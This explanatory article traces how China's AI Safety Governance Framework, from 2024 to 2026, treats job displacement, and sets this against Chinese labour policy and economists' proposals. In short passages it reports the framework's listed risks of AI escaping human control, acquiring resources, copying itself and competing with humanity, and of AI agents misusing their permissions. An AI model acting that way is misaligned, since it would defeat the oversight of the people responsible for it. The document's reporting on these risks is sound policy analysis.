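# Job displacement in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

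## The 2024 framework and its one mention of employment

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. TC260, the country's standards committee for cybersecurity, published Framework 1.0 in September 2024, Framework 2.0 in September 2025 and Framework 3.0 in September 2026. The framework has no legal force, but it has guided some of the technical standards that TC260 has worked on since. Framework 2.0 was the first version to list the risk of job displacement, meaning the loss of jobs or of demand for human labour because AI does the work. Framework 1.0 uses the word "employment" once, in a sentence about people's changing views.

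### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration

TC260 is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, formerly called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee in English. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body, and writes standards on cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. According to SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardization, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Standardization Administration, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology lead the committee. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, chaired TC260 in December 2024 and, going by the meeting agenda in SESEC (2026), still did in March 2026.

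The CAC started out controlling online content. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how it also became China's leading AI regulator. Under 2023 rules, companies must test their generative AI models for safety and submit them to the CAC before releasing them to the public. The CAC and the other two agencies that oversee TC260 are not responsible for labour policy, which may partly explain why Framework 1.0 contains so little about jobs.

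TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, an annual public awareness event. TC260's English title uses "safety", while the report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), uses "security". The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) means both, which matters for some of the headings below.

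TC260's stated purpose in writing Framework 1.0 was to implement a diplomatic programme that China had launched in October 2023, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023). In the Initiative, the Chinese government called on all countries to develop frameworks and standards for AI, to test systems according to their level of risk, and to keep AI under human control. Framework 1.0 repeats several of the Initiative's phrases, including "people-centered approach" and the description of AI as "a new area of human development". The Initiative does not mention employment, so TC260 did not take that subject from it.

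Qiu (2024) reported in *Governance framework promotes AI security* that TC260 presented the framework to its domestic audience as technical guidance for AI research and application. Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, counted it among the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

### Legal force

Framework 1.0 is not a law, regulation or national standard, as the Beijing lawyer Dehao Zhang pointed out in *China*, an overview for the legal service DataGuidance. China has five tiers of standards (national, sector, local, association and enterprise), and only some national standards are mandatory, according to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*. Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* lists the codes that national documents carry: GB for mandatory standards, GB/T for voluntary ones and GB/Z for technical guidance. Framework 1.0 has none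 of these codes. The CAC called Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260 in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and the label fits the 2024 version equally well.

A company that ignores the framework therefore breaks no rule, but the text still has consequences. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, observe that by January 2025, four months after the release, TC260 had drafted a map of the technical standards needed to put the framework into practice. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. A risk that comes with a concrete countermeasure is presumably more likely to end up in a standard, so the details of what the framework says about employment are worth following.

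### Two classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) approaches risk from "two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". Inherent risks come from models, algorithms, data and computing systems, while application risks come from how people use, misuse or abuse AI. Each class has thirteen entries.

| Class | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Explainability; bias and discrimination; robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
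| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection and use; harmful or poisoned training data; poor annotation; leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Defects and backdoors; computing infrastructure; supply chain |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; deception of users and of identity checks; leaks through careless use; cyberattacks; flaws that spread when developers reuse models |
| Application | Real-world | "Traditional economic and social security risks"; crime; misuse of dual-use technology, including for weapons |
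| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; challenges to traditional social order; AI beyond human control |

DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes that the scheme classifies risks by type but does not rate their severity. A risk's place in the list therefore doesn't indicate how much it concerned the drafters.

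In the 2024 framework, TC260 traces the risks to technical flaws and to misuse, abuse or malicious use. Job displacement fits neither category. If a publisher buys a translation system that works and then lets its translators go, the product has no defect and the publisher has not abused it. The translators lose their income because the system did what the buyer wanted. TC260 covered this kind of harm in Framework 2.0 by adding a third class, derivative risk (衍生安全风险), for risks that the spread of AI creates for society, the environment, ethics or human control.

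### The misdated category

Some later accounts attribute the derivative category to the 2024 text. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in a piece on the 2025 revision that version 1.0 already had three types of risk. Its examples of the derivative type were job displacement, the electricity use of data centres, students losing their creativity by relying on AI, and AI developing self-awareness beyond human control.

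Only the last of these examples is in Framework 1.0, where TC260 classed it as an application risk, in the ethical group. The framework has no entry on electricity use and mentions "energy" only as one of the sectors that use AI. It has no entry on students' creativity either; the warning Sheehan and Singer quote about "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" comes from Framework 2.0. Job displacement is also missing, as the next part shows. The newsletter also lists flaws in chips and software as application risks, but the 2024 text puts defects, backdoors and supply chains under inherent risks. The most likely explanation is that the writer applied the 2025 scheme to the earlier document.

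Two early accounts of Framework 1.0, DLA Piper's (published three days after the release) and Zhang's, list two categories of risk. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, likewise said in a 2026 television interview that the 2024 version covered inherent and application risks, and that the 2025 version added derivative risks, "such as challenges to employment". China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts the interview.

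### The sentence on employment

Employment appears once in the 2024 framework, in the single sentence that makes up entry 3.2.4(b) of the ethical group, "Risks of challenging traditional social order". TC260 writes that AI may bring "tremendous changes in production tools and relations", and that these changes speed up the rebuilding of traditional industries, unsettle the social order, and transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education".

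In this wording, AI transforms views of employment. A graduate who no longer expects a job for life, for example, has a changed view of employment but may well be in work. The same verb also applies to fertility and education, so the phrase is hard to read as shorthand for layoffs. The entry does not cover unemployment, wages, the demand for labour or which workers might lose out.

The sentence can be read as implying job losses. "Relations of production" is a Marxist term for economic relationships, including those between employers and workers, and a Chinese official would probably take it as more than a remark about opinion. And if AI rebuilds whole industries, some of the people in them will surely lose their jobs. Sheehan and Singer call the passage a "brief and ambiguous reference to labor", which seems about right. TC260 did not explicitly mention job losses until the following year,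 when it warned of falling demand for labour.

Entry 3.2.2(a), in the real-world group, is headed "Inducing traditional economic and social security risks". "Security" here translates 安全, in the sense of safety from harm, though an English reader could easily expect the entry to cover unemployment and pensions. TC260 is concerned with AI in finance, energy, telecommunications, transport and daily life, with self-driving cars and automated diagnosis as examples. Models can hallucinate or make wrong decisions, and improper use or attacks can make systems slow down, stop or go out of control. These failures can injure people, cause them to lose property, and harm economic and social stability.

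So the cause of harm in 3.2.2(a) is always a failure. The entry covers a driverless taxi misjudging a junction, but not drivers losing work because the taxi performs so well that the operator stops hiring them, even though their losses are economic and social in the ordinary sense. Better engineering reduces the risk in 3.2.2(a) but may well increase job displacement.

### The measures beside it

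Framework 1.0 ends with a table that matches every risk to two kinds of response. Technical countermeasures are steps for developers, providers or users of AI. Comprehensive governance measures are policy and institutional steps that TC260 recommends alongside them. For the entry on social order, the table lists two technical countermeasures, 4.2.4(a) and 4.2.4(b).

Under 4.2.4(a), those who build and run AI systems should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, among other things. Of the grounds listed, occupation is the most closely related to employment. A recruitment model that met this requirement would treat a former miner and a former clerk alike, but filtering its training data would not change how many jobs the employer has to fill.

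Under 4.2.4(b), AI systems in key sectors (government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health) should have efficient emergency management and control measures. These measures are for systems that are going wrong, so they would not apply when a hospital replaces its records staff with software that works.

The rest of the table suggests why these two measures are paired with a challenge to the social order. The ethical group has three entries but only two countermeasures. TC260 matched the entry on discrimination to data filtering and the entry on uncontrollable AI to the emergency controls, and both pairings make sense. The entry on social order sits between them and gets both measures, with none of its own. It is hard to think of a technical countermeasure to changing views on employment, so TC260 may simply have reused the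 measures it had for the other two entries.

The governance column is no more specific. TC260 lists five measures for the application risks as a group: graded management of AI applications, traceability of AI services, training of talent, public education together with industry self-regulation and social supervision, and international cooperation. The training measure, 5.8, is about "AI safety talents" and offers nothing to workers displaced by AI. It calls for schools and research institutions to train people in the design, development and governance of AI safety, and for the country to cultivate top specialists, including in autonomous driving, intelligent healthcare and brain-computer interfaces.

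Two of the other measures are somewhat more relevant to job displacement. Measure 5.9 includes training for staff in government, enterprises and public services, but the training covers the safe and proper use of AI, so it helps people who still have a job. Measure 5.1 would let the authorities impose requirements on the adoption of AI by particular users and in particular settings. In principle, a government could use this power to slow the replacement of workers, but TC260 says the measure is meant to prevent abuse.

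The guidelines at the end of the document, separate from the table, come closest to giving a reason to keep staff. TC260 advises users in key sectors to weigh the "long-term and potential impacts" of AI before they adopt it, and to stay able to switch quickly to "human-based or traditional methods" after an accident. An organisation can hardly do that if nobody on staff knows how the work was done before. But the advice is meant to keep services running and applies only to key sectors, so it would not protect the publisher's translators.

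## The 2025 revision: job displacement becomes a derivative risk

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, again during the annual cybersecurity week. Its new class of derivative risks has several entries, including the warning that demand for traditional labour is falling.

### Authors and timing

The CAC again guided the work. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the CAC's announcement, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT-CC) brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements also name universities and leading laboratories, and that the companies include Alibaba and Huawei. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily treats the government as the drafter and these bodies as its partners (Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*).

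The announcement doesn't mention the labour ministry or the trade unions. If specialists in security and AI wrote most of the text, that might help explain why it covers economics so briefly.

TC260 revised the framework after only a year because AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to the preface (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The preface mentions in particular that reasoning models had become much more capable and that developers had released small, efficient models that anyone could download and run. Neither point is about employment, but the second is clearly relevant to it, because a firm of twenty people can now automate work that only a large company could have afforded to automate before.

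### The passage on labour

The warning is two sentences long in the English version that Jiang quotes. According to the warning, AI changes the forces and relations of production; capital, technology and data then become more important in the economy, labour loses value, and demand for "traditional labor" falls.

The first step uses Marxist terms. The forces of production are the tools, machines, technical knowledge and workers' abilities that a society uses to produce things. Marxists expect a large enough change in these forces to upset the relations of production, a term TC260 had already used in 2024. For example, a warehouse that installs sorting robots changes its forces of production. If the owner then replaces permanent staff with agency workers hired by the shift, the relations of production change too.

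For the remaining steps, TC260 switches to standard economic terms, in which a factor of production is an input such as land, labour or capital. Chinese economic policy also counts technology and data as factors. In the official English text, which Sheehan and Singer quote, "the value of labor as a production factor" diminishes. Labour loses value in this sense when an employer can get the same output with less of it, or when other inputs contribute more to what the firm earns.

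The two vocabularies aren't fully consistent. In Marx's theory, human labour is the source of all new value, so it is odd to say that labour is losing value to data. Chinese Marxists are still arguing about how AI fits into the theory. Zeng Xiankui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that AI itself does not count as labour, and sees this question as underlying many of the debates (Zeng (2026), in *需求供给结合视域下人工智能对劳动及就业冲击探析*). TC260 doesn't take a side, and doesn't need to for its warning to make sense.

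The last step, from labour's lower value to lower demand for it, is the weakest. The number of workers a firm needs is its output divided by the output of each worker. An insurer with 100 clerks who each process ten claims a day can handle 1,000 claims a day. If an AI system doubles each clerk's output, the insurer needs only 50 clerks to process the same number of claims. But if it also cuts its prices and attracts enough customers to bring in 2,000 claims a day, it still needs all 100. Labour has then become less important relative to technology, because wages are a smaller part of the cost of each claim, but the number of jobs hasn't changed. Demand for labour falls only where output grows more slowly than productivity, and TC260 gives no reason to expect that.

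The economist Cai Fang (2025), in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, argues that AI both creates and destroys jobs, but that the new jobs may be fewer than the old ones and arrive later. If so, the fall in demand for labor could be real even if AI eventually creates a lot of work, because a clerk who loses a job this year can't wait for an occupation that doesn't exist yet. Cai also thinks the balance depends on how people develop and apply AI, and wants law and policy to steer developers away from replacing workers as a goal.

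That is a disagreement with the framework, or at least with its wording, in which the fall in demand simply follows from AI's advance. An article on the Marxism Research Network, a Chinese academic site, makes a similar objection on Marxist grounds. It accepts that AI in practice favours capital over labour, but denies that the technology makes this inevitable. Marx remarked that machinery is "no more an economic category than the ox" pulling a plough. A machine's effect on workers' incomes depends on the relations of production in which its owner uses it. If so, job displacement is caused partly by ownership and employment, and a list of risks from AI would capture only some of its causes.

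### What the warning leaves out

TC260 gives no figures for the decline, which is "significant" in the official English and "marked" in Jiang's version. The passage uses the present tense, as if the decline had already begun, but gives no starting date or forecast. By contrast, TC260 places the possibility of AI developing self-awareness "in the future".

The passage names no occupations either. "Traditional labor" might mean factory work, routine office work or any job that people did before AI. *人工智能时代劳动力市场理论与结构计量研究* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which more than half of occupations have over 50% of their tasks exposed to AI, with high-income occupations more exposed than others. Exposure means that AI could affect a task, and it doesn't necessarily lead to dismissal. Still, if the pattern holds, the workers at risk include many whose jobs few people would call traditional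 labor, and a policymaker who took the phrase to mean assembly-line work would overlook them.

The 2025 risk list doesn't mention new jobs. This is understandable, since a risk list doesn't have to include benefits, but the omission leaves readers unable to tell whether TC260 expects total employment to fall or only expects work to move from some occupations to others.

### Misuse or ordinary use

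Jiang introduces the passage by writing that "AI misuse could disrupt labor and employment structures", but the quotation that follows doesn't support the word "misuse". In it, the disruption comes from AI changing production and from other factors becoming more important than labour, not from anyone breaking a rule or using a system for the wrong purpose.

The warning's position in the framework supports the same reading. TC260 placed job displacement in a new class, derivative risks, rather than under application risks, the existing class for harm from misuse. The new class covers the effects of large-scale adoption, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework therefore now has a category for cases like that of the publisher's translators.

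### The rest of the category

The derivative class includes a wide variety of risks besides job displacement. The table combines the accounts of Jiang, SESEC, and Sheehan and Singer.

| Subject | Warning in Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Labour | Demand for traditional labour falls |
| Resources | Disorderly building of computing infrastructure speeds up the use of electricity, land and water |
| Bias | AI amplifies existing prejudice |
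| Education and research | Reliance on AI weakens people's ability to learn, do research and create |
| Research ethics | Biological information becomes easier to obtain in sensitive fields such as genetics |
| Emotional dependence | Users become attached to products that imitate people, and their behaviour changes |
| Social order | AI upsets conventional views on employment, childbirth and education |
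| Human control | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control |

The entries on labour and resources have the most in common, because in both the harm comes from the total. One data centre or automated call centre is rarely a national problem, but thousands of them may be. Emotional dependence, by contrast, can harm a single user. The entry on human control concerns what future systems might do by themselves, and one such system might be enough to cause harm.

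Employment appears twice in the table. The entry on social order nearly repeats the sentence TC260 used in 2024, when it filed the risk under ethics, and is still about people's views. The entry on labour is about how many workers employers want. Both start from AI changing production, so TC260 seems to think the same cause affects both the labour market and people's attitudes.

The repetition also helps clarify what the 2024 sentence meant. The drafters kept it and added a separate warning about labour demand, which they would have had less reason to do if they had thought the old sentence already covered job losses.

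### The countermeasures

Sheehan and Singer say the core of the framework is how it pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. For example, developers should exclude sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical material from training data to limit the spread of weapons knowledge, and build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. TC260's only countermeasure for flaws that spread from open-source models is stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. They call the new discussion of labour a "marked upgrade" on 2024 but mention no countermeasure for labour risks.

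Geopolitechs gives a longer list of measures. The technical ones include explainability, watermarking, kill switches and adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs during training so that it learns to withstand them. The governance ones include legal frameworks, ethical reviews, security for open-source software and supply chains, traceability of AI-generated content, evaluation systems and shared risk databases. The framework also has more than 30 safety guidelines for the stages from development to use. None of the examples concerns retraining, notice of dismissal, unemployment benefits or job creation. Summaries can omit details, so this doesn't prove that the framework contains nothing on employment, but it's unlikely that both accounts would leave out a substantial programme for displaced workers.

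The technical measures seem unlikely to save jobs. Kill switches, like the emergency controls of 2024, don't help when a system displaces workers by working as intended. Some of the other measures could speed up displacement. For example, an employer who hesitated to automate a claims department because the software's decisions were inexplicable would hesitate less once the software provided explanations.

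Ethical review looks more promising. A review board could in principle ask how many people a new system would put out of work and whether the employer had other jobs for them. But the board would need instructions to ask and some power to act on the answers, and neither account mentions such instructions or power.

The requirement for human control might preserve some work directly. In an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, TC260 says that people should retain "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of AI systems. Under this principle, a bank that automated its lending would need someone to approve or reject difficult loans. That could keep a few loan officers employed, but one officer with authority over the system would be enough, because the principle concerns who decides and doesn't set a number of staff.

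The gap matters more if regulators use the framework. In the interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces, Wen Yuheng, the AI law scholar, described the 2026 version as a yardstick that regulators can apply to companies even though it isn't binding. They could use it to check whether a company labels its AI-generated images, but not whether it treats the workers it no longer needs well, because the framework sets no standard for that.

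### Grading by application

Framework 2.0 also introduced a way to rate how serious a risk is. In 2024 TC260 had only mentioned the idea of grading AI systems. Under the new method, an assessor considers the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application together, then assigns one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

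Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 intends for sector regulators to adapt it to their own fields. Ten days after the release, TC260 also began to formalise the scheme, inviting organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

Job displacement is difficult to assess with this method. Suppose that 200 companies, including retailers, airlines and insurers, each buy an AI customer-service system that answers routine questions and passes difficult ones to a person. Each system is used in a harmless setting, isn't especially intelligent, and serves only one company's customers. An assessor would probably grade each system as low risk, which would be sensible for the usual dangers. But if each company cuts 25 of its 60 customer-service jobs, 5,000 jobs disappear.

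Each assessment here is correct on its own, but the loss is visible only when someone adds up the 200 cases. A method for grading applications one at a time doesn't include that step.

Scale of application is the one factor that might help. If all 200 companies rent the same system from one supplier, an assessor could treat it as a single large application and raise the grade. But the grade would then depend on how many suppliers share the market. If ten suppliers each served 20 companies, each supplier would account for only 500 of the lost jobs, and no single assessment would show the total. Scale is also a poor measure of displacement. A menu-translation app for tourists may have a hundred million users and replace almost nobody, while a specialised program with a few hundred users could replace a whole profession.

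A sector regulator could do somewhat better by counting job losses across all the companies it supervises. But customer-service workers are spread over many sectors, so no single regulator would see all 5,000 losses. Figures for a whole occupation or region would be more useful, and those come from surveys of employers and households.

Wang Yan and Wu Yijun (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, make the same general point about companies: one firm may have good business reasons to use less labour, but many firms doing so at once can put pressure on employment across the economy. They add that a company can reduce its need for workers without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people as it grows, which leaves fewer openings for young people looking for a first job. This would make the total even harder to find, because if the 200 companies had stopped replacing staff who left, there would be no layoffs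 to count.

### How much weight the warning carries

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is written mostly for a domestic audience. The labour passage could be there mainly for foreign readers, since TC260 published an official English translation and presents the framework as a contribution to global governance. But the first version had already led to Chinese standards, and the CAC released the second at a Chinese public-awareness event, a week before a UN General Assembly meeting that would have suited a diplomatic document better. Sheehan and Singer therefore take the text as reasonable evidence of what Chinese experts and officials worry about, including AI's effects on work and education.

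Sheehan and Singer don't think labour is near the top of the nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. Control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain so. Labour has played a "supplementary role", alongside privacy and discrimination.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, stressed other parts of the revision. Hong thinks one of the most important changes is the attention to extreme risks, meaning AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or that escapes control. Jiang reports that Hong also welcomed the new principle of trustworthy use and keeping AI under human control.

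Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, comes closer to discussing jobs in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang argues that the derivative category extends AI safety beyond familiar topics such as harmful content to social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. Wang says the purpose is to protect national security, social stability and the continuity of humankind. Mass unemployment would presumably threaten social stability. But protecting stability is a narrower aim than protecting workers' welfare, because a government could preserve stability while many displaced people quietly settled for worse jobs.

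Wang's reading is compatible with Sheehan and Singer's, because Wang describes what a non-binding document now covers, while they describe what the authorities have been willing to enforce. Enforcement is usually the better guide to priorities, but the CAC is not responsible for labour policy, so its binding rules would contain little about jobs even if the leadership were very worried about them. The government did ask employers in October 2026 to give advance notice and job-transition help before large AI deployments, but the request came from the State Council's General Office, as EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reports.

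## The 2026 revision and Chinese policy on AI and jobs

TC260 released Framework 3.0 in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week. It kept the class of derivative risks, but most of its new material covers AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. Employers buy both largely to do work that people do now. The framework is still not binding, so any protection for those workers has to come from other parts of the government.

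### Authors and priorities

The CAC guided the drafting, as it had in 2025. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, TC260 worked with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and research institutes and companies. The notice again names no labour body.

In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) attributes the revision to AI's move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". Models had become better at planning long tasks and remembering what they had already done, and products such as work assistants and agent phones had brought AI from a few specialist settings to ordinary users. The preface also warns of automated cyberattacks, online risks that spill over into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

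That list doesn't include labour. The preface does mention changes in the forces of production, which the 2025 warning on jobs began with, but it presents them as a contribution of AI and contrasts them with the new risks. The shift may mean little, since a preface has room for only a few subjects. But it fits the statement of aims on the next page, where TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority".

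The officials and experts who spoke to state television about the release also raised technical concerns. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre identifies gaps in routine testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, and in handling risks that cut across AI, data security and personal information. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

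### Agents and robots at work

AI law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that the separate treatment of agents and embodied AI marks a "structural shift", because an agent's actions on a computer now affect the physical world, China Daily reports. TC260 lists four kinds of risk for each. An agent may misuse its permissions, misunderstand the task, rely on a tool that an attacker has taken over, or store false or sensitive information in its memory. A robot may misread its surroundings, cause an accident, harm someone it works closely with, or pass a fault on to other machines.

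The examples for embodied AI are mostly workplaces: factories, operating theatres, transport, nursing care and warehouses. In each, TC260 is worried about malfunction, attack or bad design, so these entries, like the 2024 one on economic and social security, don't cover jobs lost to robots that work well.

Agents also make it easier to displace office workers. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, but a clerk still has to look up the account, approve the payment and send the letter. An agent with access to the accounts and the email system can do all of that. Restricting the agent's permissions so that a clerk must approve any refund above 500 yuan would reduce the security risk and keep some of the clerk's work. But the framework is meant to make agents more reliable, and employers would probably raise the limit as that happened.

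### The derivative class in 2026

TC260 now introduces derivative risks by describing AI as a science that simulates, extends and expands human intelligence. It says AI used in this way affects social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and may even escape human control. The English edition translates the Chinese term for these risks as "secondary safety risks" in the heading of the risk list and as "derivative safety risks" in the heading of the countermeasures.

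Employment is part of social structure in any ordinary sense, so job displacement fits this definition as well as it fitted the 2025 one. But the 2025 warning about "traditional labor" may have been reworded or dropped. Comments on the release don't show whether it was kept, since Wen mentions employment only when describing Framework 2.0 and the report from 央广网 doesn't mention jobs.

In the Chinese edition, the derivative risks take up about two pages and the application risks about six. The countermeasures for derivative risks take up about one page, while an appendix on managing the risks of agents runs to about nine. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, but a single page covering everything from environmental damage to loss of human control leaves little room for a programme for displaced workers.

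TC260 also kept the three factors for grading a risk, so the method is still likely to miss job losses spread over many companies.

### Adoption as official policy

The State Council, China's cabinet, has more power over employers than TC260 does. Its General Office made the October 2026 request for advance notice and job-transition help about a month after Framework 3.0 came out. The request addresses job displacement more directly than the framework's technical measures do, because it concerns an employer's decision to bring in AI. Notice gives workers time to look for another job, but this helps only if jobs are available.

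The State Council also wants companies to adopt AI quickly. In August 2025 it issued "opinions", a type of policy document, on the "AI Plus" initiative. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government think tank, describes the initiative in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* as a systematic effort to spread AI throughout society. The think tank compares the process to a flywheel, in which innovation leads to new uses, which lead to more innovation. It wants safety built into this process but does not object to speeding it up.

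A second set of opinions, on AI agents, followed on 8 May 2026. The CAC issued it jointly with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), but not with the labour ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls the opinions the first Chinese document to treat agents systematically both as future digital infrastructure and as something to govern.

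The CAC helped promote agents in May and guided a framework on their dangers in September. These aims are compatible when the danger is a hijacked agent, since companies will adopt agents more readily once they trust them. They may conflict over job displacement, which wider adoption could cause.

An AI law could in principle turn requests to employers into duties. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered "expert draft AI Laws" in its 15 October 2026 issue. Such drafts may influence legislators, but employers have no duty to follow them.

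Public anger may have a more immediate effect. Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2025 analysis of the framework, argues in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that collective action over economic harm tends to get the Communist Party's attention. The Party also watches closely for anger and anxiety online, with help from its censorship system. This is partly why Sheehan gives credence to an account of drivers organising a strike against robotaxis. Sheehan also describes about four years of deep anxiety over employment in China, but admits that this impression is "largely vibes-based".

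If Sheehan is right, the government will respond more readily to some losses than to others. Taxi drivers share an occupation and can see the vehicles taking their fares, but a graduate rejected by 40 companies because each had bought an AI agent for its junior work has no one in particular to strike against.

### Survey evidence

Li Tao and Luo Ao (2026), of Beijing Normal University, studied AI's effects on employment in *智能时代的就业生态韧性建构*. They collected 405 questionnaires from several industries and interviewed 40 policymakers, practitioners and academic experts. They conclude that AI breaks up traditional jobs but makes new forms of employment possible. The main weaknesses they identify are growing structural unemployment (a mismatch between workers' skills and the vacancies) and retraining that lags behind the change.

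Li and Luo interpret these results with a theory from the ecologist C. S. Holling. A system has engineering resilience if it returns quickly to its earlier state after a shock. It has ecological resilience if it can absorb the shock by reorganising and keep working. Li and Luo want policy to aim for ecological resilience. A programme that finds a replaced typist another typing job aims for engineering resilience, which is of little use if typing jobs are disappearing everywhere.

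The study's method is suited to finding out how people experience the change and where they think policy is failing. It can't show how many jobs China has gained or lost, and with only 405 questionnaires it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak labour market. The study therefore supports the idea that workers are adjusting too slowly, but it doesn't confirm TC260's stronger 2025 claim that demand for traditional labour is falling significantly.

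Lu and Gui (2025), in *Impact analysis of artificial intelligence technology on employment and income in China*, also expect a mismatch between workers and jobs. They add that AI is very likely to widen income gaps even as it raises productivity, and that vulnerable groups may find it harder to get work.

### Cai Fang's case for steering AI

In a 2025 paper on steering developers away from replacing workers, the economist Cai Fang calls for AI development to "align" with China's employment-first strategy. AI researchers normally use the word to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend, but Cai applies it to the direction of the technology as a whole.

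Cai supports this with two claims. The first is that cutting labour isn't the only way to raise productivity. A hospital whose software halves the time it takes to read a scan can dismiss half its radiologists, or it can keep them all and examine twice as many patients. Output per radiologist doubles either way. The second claim is that higher productivity isn't the only purpose of innovation. A care home might use AI for its paperwork so that nurses can spend longer with each resident, which could be an improvement even if the number of residents per nurse stayed the same.

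One of the better objections to Cai's later advice that developers stop trying to replace labour comes from his own July 2024 article, *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* Cai wrote there that large-scale job losses were almost inevitable because of a "development paradox". Countries and companies were competing for the lead in AI as if in an arms race, and large models were extremely expensive. To earn the money back, their owners had to find more uses and customers, and the obvious way was to raise labour productivity and so reduce the need for workers. A developer who followed Cai's later advice might therefore lose the customers most willing to pay.

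The two positions are compatible if the 2024 article describes how competition works without government intervention. In that case, the steering has to be strong enough to change what is profitable, and appeals to developers' sense of responsibility won't do that.

Official policy may make it harder to steer AI's effects on jobs. In 2024 Cai proposed that governments try to create new jobs as fast as old ones disappear, keep training in step with replacement, raise productivity across all industries together, and share the gains with workers as they arrive. Rapid adoption could help with productivity, since the AI Plus initiative is meant to reach the whole economy. But it works against the aims for new jobs and training, because a company can install an AI agent within weeks, while a claims clerk may need two years to qualify for another occupation.

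### Welfare, schooling and household registration

Cai expected displaced workers to end up in one of five kinds of work, several of which he named after economists or politicians.

| Where workers go | Cai's name | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled jobs | "Mnuchin-style", after an optimistic former US Treasury secretary | They usually go to other people, often of another generation |
| Less productive industries | "Reverse Kuznets" | Pay is lower and the work less formal |
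| Fields such as the performing arts, where productivity is hard to raise | Baumol | The number of jobs can't grow indefinitely |
| Jobs that new consumer tastes create | "Say's law" | They depend on earlier gains in productivity |
| Activities that society newly counts as work, or life on a basic income | "Keynesian" | Society must be able to afford the payments |

The second row is a reason not to rely on the unemployment rate, because a machine operator who becomes a delivery rider on half the pay still counts as employed. Displacement could therefore do a lot of damage while the rate hardly changed.

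Cai thought AI was destroying jobs faster than it created them, and that the gap was growing, so he recommended that China urgently build a welfare state. He wanted benefits to be universal because officials would find it increasingly hard to distinguish people who couldn't find work from those who chose not to look. He also wanted free or compulsory education to last much longer, ideally starting at age three or four. He thought people still had an advantage over AI in empathy and other non-cognitive abilities, which children develop best at that age.

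Cai gave the highest priority to reforming household registration (*hukou*), which ties access to many public services to a person's registered home district. Migrant workers often leave their children behind with relatives, partly because the children would have trouble getting into city schools. Cai argued that neither schools nor society can replace parents in developing the abilities that children will need alongside AI.

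These proposals would take effect at different speeds. Schooling from age three would come too late for workers whom AI agents replace in 2026, because a child who started that year would not turn 18 until 2041. Universal benefits could help immediately. Registration reform could provide some immediate and some long-term help, because Cai also wants to remove the barriers that migrants face in training, employment and social security. A migrant who lost a factory job could then retrain in the city instead of returning to a village with less work.

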